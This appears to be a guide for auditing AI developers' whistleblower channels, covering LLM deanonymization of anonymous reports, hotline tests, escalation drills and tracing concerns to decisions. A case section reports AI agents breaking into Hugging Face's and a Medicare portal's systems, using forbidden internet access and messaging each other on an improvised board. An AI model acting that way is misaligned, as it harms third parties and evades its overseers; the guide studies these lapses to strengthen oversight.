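An employer trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report would usually start with a short list of suspects. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested a language model on a similar task, using the titles and abstracts of scientific papers. For each paper, the model chose among five researchers in the same field, one of whom was an actual author. It was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 11% for a group of graduate researchers. The study used an older model, so current ones may well do better.

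These results help to judge whether the eightfold difference in the example is realistic. If the model's wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other four candidates, it would pick the true author about three times as often as any one of them. With a factor of three instead of eight, the suspect in the meeting example would be 60% likely to be the author, still nearly twice as likely as before anyone looked at style.

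Employers also have far more writing samples than outsiders do. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could recognise articles by a particular journalist. The agent's F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.67 with 10 samples of the journalist's work and 0.83 with 500. When the agent had to choose among three journalists, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.60. Most engineers have probably sent their colleagues more than 500 messages.

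Models can also identify writers from the facts they mention instead of their style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users. An agent with web search identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost $1 to $4. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were easier to find than people trying to hide. The agent also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work.

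None of these studies used short internal safety reports, which could be either harder or easier to attribute. Short texts give a model less evidence: Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000. Colleagues also tend to write about the same subjects in similar technical language. But the employer has few candidates, many samples of their writing and a good idea of who worked on what. An auditor should assume that writing style can show which of three or four suspects wrote a report, and that it can sometimes identify a well-published researcher without any other clues.

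Rewriting a report with AI helps only partly. In a test by Desai and colleagues on a smaller set of private reviews, rewriting cut the accuracy of two models from about 41% to 15%. But rewriting for style doesn't remove the facts, and an engineer at an AI developer who pastes the draft into the company's chatbot may create another log.

### Five checks

The auditor starts with the hotline provider's contract. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata, but the provider may still store it. The contract should specify which internet addresses, phone numbers, voice recordings and times the provider keeps, and for how long. It should also bar the provider from giving this data to the developer or letting the developer's administrators change the settings. To check what the provider actually stores, the auditor asks for the complete record of a test report, never a real one.

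Next, the auditor follows that test report through the developer's own systems. With written permission from a board committee, the auditor submits it from an ordinary staff laptop in the office, and again from a personal phone on a mobile network. The security team then looks for traces. If, for example, the sign-on system recorded the laptop's visit and the security software saved an image of the half-finished form, staff who report from a work laptop could be identified even though the provider's log is empty. The developer should say this in its staff guidance.

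The security team must search only for the test account and devices. If it looks up everyone who visited the hotline's website that week, the audit itself may expose a real reporter.

The auditor should also list every account that can open case files, including those of system administrators and any internal search tool or AI assistant, and compare the list with the people who need to know. At OpenAI, the Security team may lead some misconduct investigations. Security teams usually control network logs too, so the auditor should check that an investigator cannot use those logs to identify an anonymous reporter.

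A written rule should require handlers to reduce the details that could identify a report's author before forwarding it. Deleting names is not enough. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that the remaining details can still lead to re-identification. Handlers can use meeting invitations and document access lists to count how many people knew each fact. For example, "At Tuesday's meeting, the test lead mentioned 300 unfinished attempts" could become "Test records show that the software counted 300 unfinished attempts as failures."

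The reworded sentence protects the reporter without weakening the warning. Handlers could easily cut too much, though, as managers did when they shortened the O-ring analysis before the Challenger launch. The reporter should approve the reworded text, and the auditor should compare it with the original to check that it keeps the numbers and doubts. If only two people could know the central fact, no rewording will hide the reporter. The handler could instead request the records of every recent test, so that the request doesn't reveal which test prompted it.

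Finally, the auditor checks that the form works on a personal phone without a company login. Evidence is harder to send this way. OpenAI's policy, for example, lists taking documents outside its IT system as misconduct "unless protected by law", and an engineer may not know whether a particular report is protected. A good form lets the reporter identify the evidence, such as by test number and date, so that the handler can retrieve it.

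### What anonymity costs, and how to reduce the cost

The details that make a report possible to check often also expose the reporter. A cautious engineer might write only that "a recent safety test was unreliable", which gives an investigator very little to look for. The handler also cannot ask an anonymous reporter in person what they meant. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate misconduct reports that are too vague.

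Anonymous reporters can also abuse the channel, since they risk little by making a false accusation. They could even frame a colleague by imitating that person's writing style. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. The model later attributed at least one imitation to the real user for 45% of the accounts that were very familiar to it and that it could already identify from genuine comments. This is another reason not to treat a match in style as proof of authorship.

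Refusing anonymous reports would do more harm than good. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented in nearly a decade. Sixteen of the 30 were about AI safety. AIWI selected the cases, so they do not measure how common anonymous reporting is, but they suggest that many insiders will not speak under their own names. A developer can limit abuse by treating each anonymous report only as a reason to look for evidence.

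Two-way anonymous messaging through the hotline solves much of the problem of following up with anonymous reporters. OpenAI's Integrity Line allows this, and reporters can decline to answer questions or to meet. Handlers should ask about the evidence, not the reporter. For example, "Which test run shows this?" is safer than "How did you find out?" The auditor can read a sample of past messages to see which kind of question handlers ask.

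A trusted intermediary, such as an outside lawyer or ombudsman, knows who the reporter is and can confirm that they work at the company and could have seen what they describe, which makes abuse harder. The intermediary then rewrites the concern in neutral language to hide the reporter's style. This protects the reporter only if the intermediary keeps their identity secret, so the auditor should check who pays the intermediary, whether the developer can dismiss them, and whether a court could force them to reveal the name. A reporter's own lawyer usually offers the strongest protection against forced disclosure, and AIWI advises people to consult one before they speak up.

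An engineer who mainly needs to know whether a worry is justified can often get an answer from an outside expert by asking a general question, such as "If a test counts unfinished attempts as failures, how should the result be reported?" The engineer doesn't have to name the company or the model, or give the 12% result or the 20% threshold. The expert could reply that the result should be a range, not a single figure.

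A developer can make this easier by paying an independent organisation to run such a consultation service and agreeing never to ask who used it. The organisation should screen each question for confidential details before an expert sees it, and use experts who don't work for a competitor. An expert who cannot see the test records can explain why the counting method is wrong but cannot tell whether this model is dangerous. The engineer still has to take the concern to somebody inside the company, but can describe the flaw precisely and cite a general principle instead of a remark from a meeting that only three people would remember.

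## Testing channels with simulated concerns and drills

An auditor can send a simulated concern, which is a scripted report authorised in advance, through a real channel to see what happens to it. In an escalation drill, staff and leaders practise moving an urgent concern to a decision. Both methods can reveal a broken reporting form before a worried employee has to rely on it.

### Soltes's test of corporate hotlines

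In 2017 Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of large American companies without warning them. Soltes (2020) reported in *Paper Versus Practice* that a fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), contains detailed tables.

Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 in two stock indexes of large and medium-sized firms. He called each hotline and asked to make an anonymous report. Once the person answering agreed, Soltes said he would call back later. He also followed every web link. He found obstacles at 49 companies and none at 182. He could not test the other 19 because some companies put their hotline details behind a staff login.

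Of the 53 obstacles, 43 were on the web. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to a hotline provider's general homepage, where a visitor could not find the company's own form. Thirteen forms required details such as a location but did not offer accurate options for the company. Four email addresses bounced messages, and two phone lines were dead. By Soltes's definition, 16 of the obstacles were serious enough to block a report through the affected channel.

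Some channels worked but did not protect anonymity. One email address described as anonymous accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

Hiring a well-known provider did not prevent these faults. Two firms, NAVEX and Convercent, ran more than 90% of the web hotlines in the sample, and Anthropic also uses NAVEX. Surprisingly, obstacles were more likely at companies that a statistical model predicted would have stronger internal controls. Soltes suggests that these companies' hotlines may get less use. If so, a fault could go unnoticed for years. The same could easily happen at an AI developer that receives few reports.

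Soltes then submitted written questions about four situations: a favour for a city council member, a supervisor's request to delay paying invoices, a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally, and pressure to drink with clients. His tables cover 638 of these inquiries. Companies closed 64 of them (10%) without replying or left them unanswered for two weeks. Most working hotlines therefore replied, but the average first reply took 4.7 days. An engineer who raised a concern ten days before a release would have spent nearly half that time waiting.

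The answers were less reassuring. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer to the council member's request without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies referred the question about invoices to human resources, although it could have involved false accounting. An auditor should therefore check the quality of the replies as well as their speed.

Soltes did not answer companies' follow-up questions, so he could not see how they would have resolved each matter or whether an executive would have heard about it. An auditor with the developer's permission can follow a simulated concern all the way to its decision-makers.

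### Four tests of rising realism

The limits below are suggestions, and the auditor and the developer should agree on the final ones before testing starts.

| | Contact check | Scripted concern | Table-top exercise | Unannounced drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Head of Compliance and the hotline provider | Chair of a board committee, in writing | Chief executive and committee chair | Committee chair, in writing, after legal advice |
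| Who knows | The people who authorised it, but not those who answer | The chair, one lawyer and a contact at the provider | Everyone taking part | The chair, one lawyer, a contact at the provider, the release manager and one member of the testing team |
| Script | "Can I make an anonymous report here?" | A question about a possible fault in a safety test | A problem that gets worse in stages | An urgent fault in a release due within days |
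| Clock | Five minutes for each call or form | The developer's own deadlines, or two weeks if it has none | Three hours, representing three days | 24 hours to reach an executive and 48 to get a decision |
| Pass mark | Every channel works | A reply on time from someone who understood the question | Everyone names the same person as able to stop the launch, and that person decides | The executive reads the original warning in time and gives reasons for a decision |
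| Stopping rule | End the call before the operator opens a case | Stop before anyone interviews staff, or after four hours of investigators' work | Pause if a real fault comes to light | Stop if the drill could affect a real release, person or emergency |

**Contact check.** The auditor lists every number, form and address in the policy, the intranet, the training slides and the public website. These sources can differ. For example, Anthropic gave staff a revised reporting policy with more channels in February but did not publish it until 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). The list should also include channels outside the main policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns. The auditor should send a real message to each email address, and can label it as a test. If the developer promises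 a phone line that is always open, the auditor should call it at least once at 3 a.m.

When an auditor tests a channel with a scripted concern, choosing whom to tell about the test is difficult because many people may see the concern. In The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a report for internal auditors, 41% of organisations ran their hotlines entirely in-house, while 54% used an outside firm for at least part of the work. One organisation had a working group from five departments, including Legal and Security, that met regularly to distribute reports. If an auditor tells one member of such a group about a test, the others may soon find out, so the board should authorise the test.

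The script should be worded as a question about something that might go wrong, without accusing anyone. Soltes wrote his inquiries this way, using words such as "suppose", after his university's lawyers raised the risk of a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation. The board's written consent greatly reduces that risk for an auditor, but a question is still less likely than an accusation to start an expensive investigation or harm a colleague.

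In a table-top exercise, executives sit together while a facilitator reads out new facts and asks what they would do. The best questions come from the developer's own rules. At OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate decides on launches, the facilitator could say that the chief executive is on an 11-hour flight and ask everyone to write down who can stop the launch. Three different names would be a serious finding. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for an urgent review when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly but sets no time limit, so the group should agree on one.

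At Anthropic, the facilitator could ask about concerns that have not yet been substantiated. Version 3.4 of the company's safety framework commits it to notify the board promptly when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. If the release is on Thursday and the investigation will end the following week, the board may be notified too late to help. Executives should decide in advance who would tell the board in such a case.

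A table-top exercise can expose a confused chain of command in an afternoon without deceiving anyone. But it cannot show whether participants would notice the same warning among 200 unread messages, because they have set aside time for the exercise and know that the problem matters.

An unannounced drill tests whether an urgent concern reaches decision-makers on an ordinary working day. The release manager knows about the drill in advance because an executive may respond correctly by ordering a delay. The manager records the order but does not carry it out, so the drill does not affect the real schedule.

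Other industries also rehearse under time pressure. US nuclear plants, for example, have long held regular emergency exercises and must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

### A script for an unannounced drill

The developer in this example plans to release a model at 10 a.m. on Thursday. At 10 a.m. on Monday the auditor submits this report through the anonymous form:

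> The biology safety results in the release paper for Thursday's model seem to come from an older version. The record is DR-114. The version we plan to ship had more training after that, and I can't find a test of it. I don't know if it is more dangerous. Can someone who is able to hold the release please look at this before Thursday?

The report names nobody, because an invented accusation could damage a real person. DR-114 is a dummy record in a separate folder, and the auditor never alters the real test records. If anyone asks the testing team, the member who knows about the drill says they cannot confirm the version before Friday.

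| Deadline | Expected step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The form accepts the report from a personal phone | It requires a company login |
| Monday, noon | A person has read the report, noticed the release date and replied | The only reply is automatic |
| Monday, 4 p.m. | A specialist in safety testing has the full text and has asked for any missing evidence | The report is waiting for a weekly meeting |
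| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The head of safety has the full text and the specialist's view | A summary leaves out the missing test |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | An executive who can delay the release has both documents, and the committee chair has been notified | The executive has heard only of a "documentation issue" |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | The executive has decided to delay, retest or release, and has recorded the reasons | Nobody has decided, or the decision relies on a softened summary |
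| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | The decision and reasons have reached the reporter, and the auditor ends the drill | The case closes without an explanation |

The auditor prepares answers to likely questions. If a handler asks for evidence, the auditor repeats the record number. If a handler asks who the reporter is or how they know, the auditor declines to say and notes the question as a possible threat to anonymity. If someone asks whether this is a test, the auditor answers, "Please handle it in the normal way."

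The developer can still pass the drill if the executive decides to release the model. The specialist might also check the real records and correctly find that somebody did test the final version. That is also a good result, but it ends the drill before the later steps are tested.

The auditor stops the drill early if anyone tries to identify the reporter, blames a colleague, prepares to contact a regulator or customer, or is needed for a real emergency. The committee chair then confirms by phone that the concern was invented. Everyone who received the report gets the same correction in writing, well before Thursday's release. If the drill uncovers a real fault, the auditor reports it as a real concern.

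### How much a set of results can prove

Small failure rates add up along an escalation path. A concern might pass from the form to an intake officer, then to a specialist, the head of safety, the executive's office and finally the executive. If each of these five handovers succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 77% of concerns (0.95⁵) would reach the executive. Nearly a quarter would be lost, even though each person's own record would look good.

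Each of five handovers would have to succeed about 99% of the time for 95% of concerns to get through. Shortening the path may be easier, since two handovers that each succeed 95% of the time deliver 90% of concerns, while five deliver 77%. Sending every concern along a second five-step route would also raise that 77% to about 95%, provided the routes fail independently. They would not be independent if the same compliance officer sorted the reports on both.

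Passing several tests in a row can also give false confidence. If a path loses a share *p* of concerns, the chance that 20 independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. So after 20 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 14%. If one of the 20 tests fails, that limit rises to about 22%. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 tests without a failure.

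Few developers could run that many tests unnoticed. Soltes cites a NAVEX survey in which the median organisation received 1.4 hotline reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 staff would receive 14 real reports a year, fewer than the 20 simulated ones. Simulated concerns are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how many concerns get lost. One failure is enough to show which step needs repair, but the estimate should rely mainly on real cases.

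### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about drills

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, made the company's Preparedness team responsible for managing safety drills. In April 2025, OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes to the framework. It said it was shifting its attention to continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards, which it considered a more durable approach.

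That is a reasonable way to test safeguards, because attackers keep finding new methods and an annual exercise soon goes out of date. But it does not replace an escalation drill, because a tester who gets a model to give dangerous advice still doesn't know whether an executive would hear about it before the release. OpenAI did not say that it had stopped drills altogether, so an auditor should ask for the date and results of the last one.

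Anthropic has also changed its published commitments. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, from May 2025, it promised to run exercises for scenarios such as pausing training, the theft of model weights and severe failures of a released model's safeguards. The list of governance commitments in version 3.4, from July 2026, doesn't include this promise, though the company may still run the exercises or have promised them elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies revise frameworks without explaining each change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a weaker commitment.

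Anthropic's reporting policy promises hotline tests, but the company could pass every one without showing that a concern can reach someone who will stop a launch. Its framework provides for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. The reviewer could ask to see the hotline test results and submit a scripted concern.

### Objections to testing people without warning

Handlers may resent discovering that they spent a stressful day on an invented problem. A developer can reduce the deception by telling all staff that tests happen, without giving dates. It can also promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. The auditor should report which step failed and leave out the handler's name. It also makes sense to start with tests that need little deception, such as checking that a phone number works, before running any that deceive executives.

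Simulated concerns also take time from people who may have real ones to investigate. The four-hour limit on a scripted concern helps. The auditor should also check with the committee chair that no urgent case is open before starting a drill. One unannounced drill a year is probably enough for most developers. A contact check takes so little time that developers could run one every quarter.

The most serious danger is that a handler will dismiss a real report as a test. Developers need a rule that everyone treats every report as real until the committee chair says otherwise. The chair should keep a sealed list of simulated reports and their case numbers, so that nobody can later excuse neglecting a report by claiming they thought it was a drill. After each test, the developer should mark the simulated report as a test in the case log and exclude it from the case statistics.

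Handlers may also recognise a test and respond unusually fast. When Soltes showed his first drafts to compliance officers, they found them too precise and neatly formatted, so he rewrote them more casually. He also varied the subjects, because less than 2% of hotline reports concern accounting and several in a row would have looked odd. An auditor faces the same problem at a developer that rarely receives safety concerns. Comparing response times with those for similar real cases can reveal special treatment. Losing a test concern is even more worrying if handlers suspected it was a test.

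Drills cannot measure fear of retaliation. The auditor who submits the report has no manager to anger or shares to lose, and already has the board's permission. A frightened engineer may give up before opening the form, and a drill tests only the steps after that point. Asking a real employee to send the script would not solve this, because the employee would know that the concern was invented and that the committee chair had approved it. A developer could pass all four tests while most of its engineers were too afraid to report anything.

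## Tracing real concerns from first mention to decision

Because drills leave out the fear of retaliation, an auditor also needs to trace real concerns from first mention to final decision. The case log contains some of these, but a concern enters it only if somebody recognises it as a report and records it. A sample drawn from the log therefore misses every concern that was lost earlier, as Rodney Rocha's unsent email about Columbia would have been. If thirty logged concerns all reached an executive, that would show only that the process works for concerns that are logged.

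### Building a second sample

The auditor needs a second sample, from places where people mention problems without meaning to file a report. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels, interviews and incident reports among the sources embedded evaluators could access, so an embedded team could collect this sample. Whoever collects it should not have seen the case log, or they will tend to find the concerns they already know about.

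- Chat messages: search the channels of teams that test and release models for phrases such as "are we sure", "not comfortable" and "before launch". Worried people often use none of these, so read a few randomly chosen days in full as well.
- Launch reviews: compare successive drafts of each release paper, including comments that somebody deleted or marked as resolved.
- Incident reports: work backwards from each incident and ask who had noticed something earlier. This finds mostly warnings that came true, so it should supply only a small part of the sample.
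- Exit interviews: read HR's notes, then phone some of the people who left. "Did you ever think a release was unsafe, and whom did you tell?" will get better answers than asking whether they used the reporting channel.

One problem with one model or decision counts as one concern, however many people mention it. Two people should classify the same batch of messages separately, because concerns are hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling.

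Searching staff chat can make staff afraid to raise concerns. The auditor should take legal advice first, leave out private messages, and keep names from management. The developer should tell staff about the search. If it preserves existing messages before the announcement, the auditor can search only what staff wrote before they knew about the search.

### Estimating how many concerns the log misses

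Suppose the log for six months contains 40 concerns, the second sample contains 25, and 10 appear in both. The log then contains 10 of the 25 sampled concerns, or 40%. If those 25 are typical, the log contains about 40% of all concerns, and the total is about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

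That simple estimate tends to run high in small samples. The Chapman formula corrects for this, with n1 as the number in the log, n2 as the number in the second sample and m as the number in both:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (41 × 26)/11 − 1 ≈ 96

The log therefore holds about 42% of the concerns (40 of 96). The two samples together contain 55 different concerns, so about 41 are in neither.

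The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 18. The 95% range runs from about 60 to 132 concerns, so the log could hold anywhere from 30% to 66% of them. Matching errors also affect the estimate. An engineer may write "truncation bug" in chat while Compliance logs the same problem as "evaluation validity". If the auditor had overlooked two of the ten matches, the estimate would have been 117.

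The formula also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a concern in the log is neither more nor less likely than any other to appear in the second sample. This is often false, because a dramatic concern gets both a log entry and a long chat thread. Suppose there are 120 concerns, 40 dramatic and 80 undramatic. The log includes 30 of the dramatic ones and 10 of the undramatic ones, while the second sample includes 20 and 5. Even if the sources are independent within each group, they will share about 16 concerns, nearly all of them dramatic. The formula then gives a total of 62, which implies that the log holds 65% of concerns when it actually holds 33%.

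The estimate can also be too high. If Compliance moves each logged case to a private channel, logged concerns will rarely appear in the chat search. With an overlap of only 5, the estimate would rise to 177. An auditor can reduce both errors by estimating loud and quiet concerns separately, if each group is large enough, and by checking how each source gets its material. Incident reports are a poor second source if Compliance automatically opens a log entry for every incident. No choice of sources will count concerns that people never mentioned to anyone.

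The 15 concerns missing from the log are firmer evidence than the total of 96, because the auditor can read them. Some will turn out not to be failures, since a manager may have fixed the problem the same afternoon, or an executive may have heard about it in a meeting and made a decision. The auditor traces all 15 to identify these cases, and traces 10 chosen at random from the log for comparison.

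### The tracing sheet

The auditor keeps one sheet for each concern and copies onto it the exact words used at each step, since a paraphrase can hide an important change. The time a recipient opened a message is better evidence than the time it was sent. If the auditor can't answer a question from the records, the entry is "unknown".

This completed sheet is for the engineer with the 300 unfinished test attempts, with invented dates and a release on Thursday 14 May.

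| Question | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | Monday 4 May, engineer to manager: "The software cut off 300 of 1,000 attempts and counted them as failures. The real rate is anywhere from 12% to 42%." | Team chat |
| First handover | Tuesday 5 May, manager to safety group: "scores may be somewhat understated" | Email |
| Second handover | Friday 8 May, safety group to release manager: "minor software issue, fix scheduled" | Draft risk assessment |
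| Third handover | Monday 11 May, release manager to executive: "testing complete, one open item" | Release paper |
| What wording changed? | The numbers went first, then the doubt about the score, then any sign that the test had a fault | Comparison of the four texts |
| Who had authority to act? | The executive, who could delay the release | Safety framework |
| When did they learn of it? | Tuesday 12 May: an open item. Tuesday 19 May: the range of 12% to 42% | Document access log, interview |
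| Decision | Tuesday 12 May: release as planned | Signed approval |
| Reason | "Cyber score 12%, below the 20% threshold" | Approval form |
| Reply to the engineer | None. The repair ticket closed on 15 May | Ticket, interview |
| Entry in the case log | None | Case log |

The executive learned the range five days after the release, so the concern arrived late as well as softened. The first handover did the most damage, because afterwards nobody could recover the numbers without going back to the engineer. The easiest fix is to forward the original wording at every handover, as with urgent notices to the committee chair.

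The auditor still has to interview people at both ends of each handover. The manager may say they also phoned the safety group and gave the full figures. If the person who took the call remembers it, the auditor updates the sheet, and the second handover becomes the main problem. If only the manager remembers it, the auditor records the call as the manager's claim.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

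In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes earlier occasions when staff saw related behaviour, including agents leaving notes for each other on an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
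| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal server | They took the server offline, and OpenAI made repairs over two days |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July |

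At least two groups of staff therefore knew about the message board before 5 July. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. They may have thought the problem was a damaged server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems four days later.

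The published facts do not establish that a concern was lost, although it looks that way. The team in May may have thought the notes were a curiosity, in which case nobody raised a concern. It is also possible that the on-call staff on 27 June had the authority to stop the test, which would mean the warning reached the right people and they misjudged it. OpenAI's account of those weeks does not identify the May team, anyone it told, or who could have stopped the test. The company now plans to clarify who decides whether to pause activity after such a discovery, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

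METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not settle these questions. Its investigators studied what the agents did, almost entirely from 7 July onwards, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. An auditor would need the May team's messages, the on-call notes from 27 June and whatever the leaders read on 5 and 6 July. Interviews would help too, but Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) report in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI has since dismissed a researcher who had been a contact for one of the evaluators, over an allegation he disputes.

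OpenAI also has a new rule that staff paged about an alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would apparently have required a pause if the alert had counted as serious enough to page them. An auditor could show the current on-call team a version of that alert with changed details and ask how they would classify it.

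How a company classifies an incident can also determine who hears about it. OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face intrusion through its usual process for security incidents. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks. If so, the information reached decision-makers, and an auditor would ask who decided not to disclose it and why. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

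### The delay in telling Australia

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

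Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported the Australian government's complaint that OpenAI had waited nearly three months to tell the agency about the breach. A tracing sheet would divide that time into two delays. It seems that nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for up to 54 days, which is a failure of detection. People at OpenAI then knew about it for at least another 29 days without telling the agency, and only this second delay is a failure of escalation.

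The wording probably added to the delay further. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", although its email also explained that its model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. Someone sorting tip-offs could easily have taken the email for another vulnerability report rather than notice of a break-in.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that telling government officials directly would have been more appropriate and that internal communication "could have been much better", Lexie White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Neither his reported answers nor Information Age's timeline shows which executives knew in August,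 who approved the email, or whether anyone argued for sending it sooner.

Kwon also said that OpenAI had made reporting of such incidents immediate. An auditor should ask whether the delay is measured from when an analyst recognises a breach or from when an executive confirms it. If it is measured from the executive's confirmation, reporting could count as immediate even after a month of internal delay.

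### The staff debate before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence. The user later became the prime suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting Canadian authorities, and police have confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Details of the internal debate come from press reports, mainly in the Wall Street Journal.

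About a dozen employees discussed going to the police, but OpenAI blocked the account instead. Reports differ on who decided not to call the police. The Decoder wrote that management did. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that leaders overruled staff who had recommended calling. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees themselves debated the matter and decided against it.

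If leaders had the full facts and overruled the staff, the escalation path worked and the threshold should change. OpenAI said the activity did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a test that is hard to meet when the concern is what someone might do months later. If the employees settled it among themselves, the auditor would ask whether they had the authority to decide and whether anyone who disagreed could have escalated the concern.

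To judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, an auditor would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and did not report. The news coverage also does not establish which managers took part, whether they read the user's own words or a summary, or whether the employees who wanted to call the police ever received a reason. The review file from June 2025, if OpenAI kept one, is the first document to request.

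## Interpreting report volumes, substantiation rates and closing times

Directors seldom have time to read tracing sheets, so they rely on totals. Australia's companies regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies and found that 81% report on their whistleblower programme to senior managers or a committee on a fixed schedule. The figure they most often include is the number of reports. An auditor can recalculate such totals from the case log fairly quickly, but each has both a reassuring and a worrying explanation.

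| Measure | Formula | Two explanations for one result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports received in a year ÷ number of employees × 100 | Low: there are few problems, or staff are afraid |
| Anonymous share | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | High: staff fear giving their names, or they trust the anonymous form |
| Substantiation rate | Reports confirmed wholly or partly ÷ all closed reports | Low: the reports are weak, or the investigations are |
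| Days to acknowledge | Date of first reply − date received (median) | Short: a handler read the report at once, or software sent a reply |
| Days to close | Date closed − date received (median) | Short: the investigators are efficient, or nobody investigated |
| Share escalated | Reports that reached a senior leader or the board ÷ all reports | Low: managers fix problems early, or they hold reports back |
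| Share answered | Reporters who received a decision and reasons ÷ all reporters with closed cases | High: people get real answers, or handlers count "case closed" as one |

A substantiation rate can vary widely depending on which cases the formula counts. Suppose a developer closed 45 cases, of which investigators confirmed 12, rejected 18 and marked 15 as having too little information. If all closed cases count, the rate is 12 out of 45, or 27%. The hotline provider NAVEX leaves out cases with too little information, which would raise the same developer's rate to 12 out of 30, or 40%.

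### Benchmarks from a hotline seller and a regulator

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that its clients received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotline software, so it benefits when companies see heavy hotline use as healthy. ASIC has no such interest, but it did not verify the companies' answers or design its sample to be statistically representative.

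| | NAVEX, 2025 | ASIC, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052 | 134 |
| Median reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| Anonymous share | 55% (median) | Over half of reports that qualified for legal protection |
| Substantiation rate | 44% (median) | 24% (average, qualifying reports only) |
| Time to close | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |

A developer with 3,000 staff would expect about 50 reports a year based on NAVEX's median and seven based on ASIC's. Much of the gap is probably due to what each organisation counted. ASIC asked only about reports made through designated whistleblower channels. Some of NAVEX's clients also log conversations with managers and emails to HR, and their median was 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for clients that log only web forms and hotline calls. This difference in what clients log is easy to miss. ASIC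 quoted NAVEX's median for 2024 as 2.21, which was the figure for clients that log every source. The overall median was 1.57.

NAVEX also excludes any client with fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company whose staff had stopped reporting would not appear in its data. In ASIC's survey, 30 companies (22%) received no reports, including six with more than 2,500 employees.

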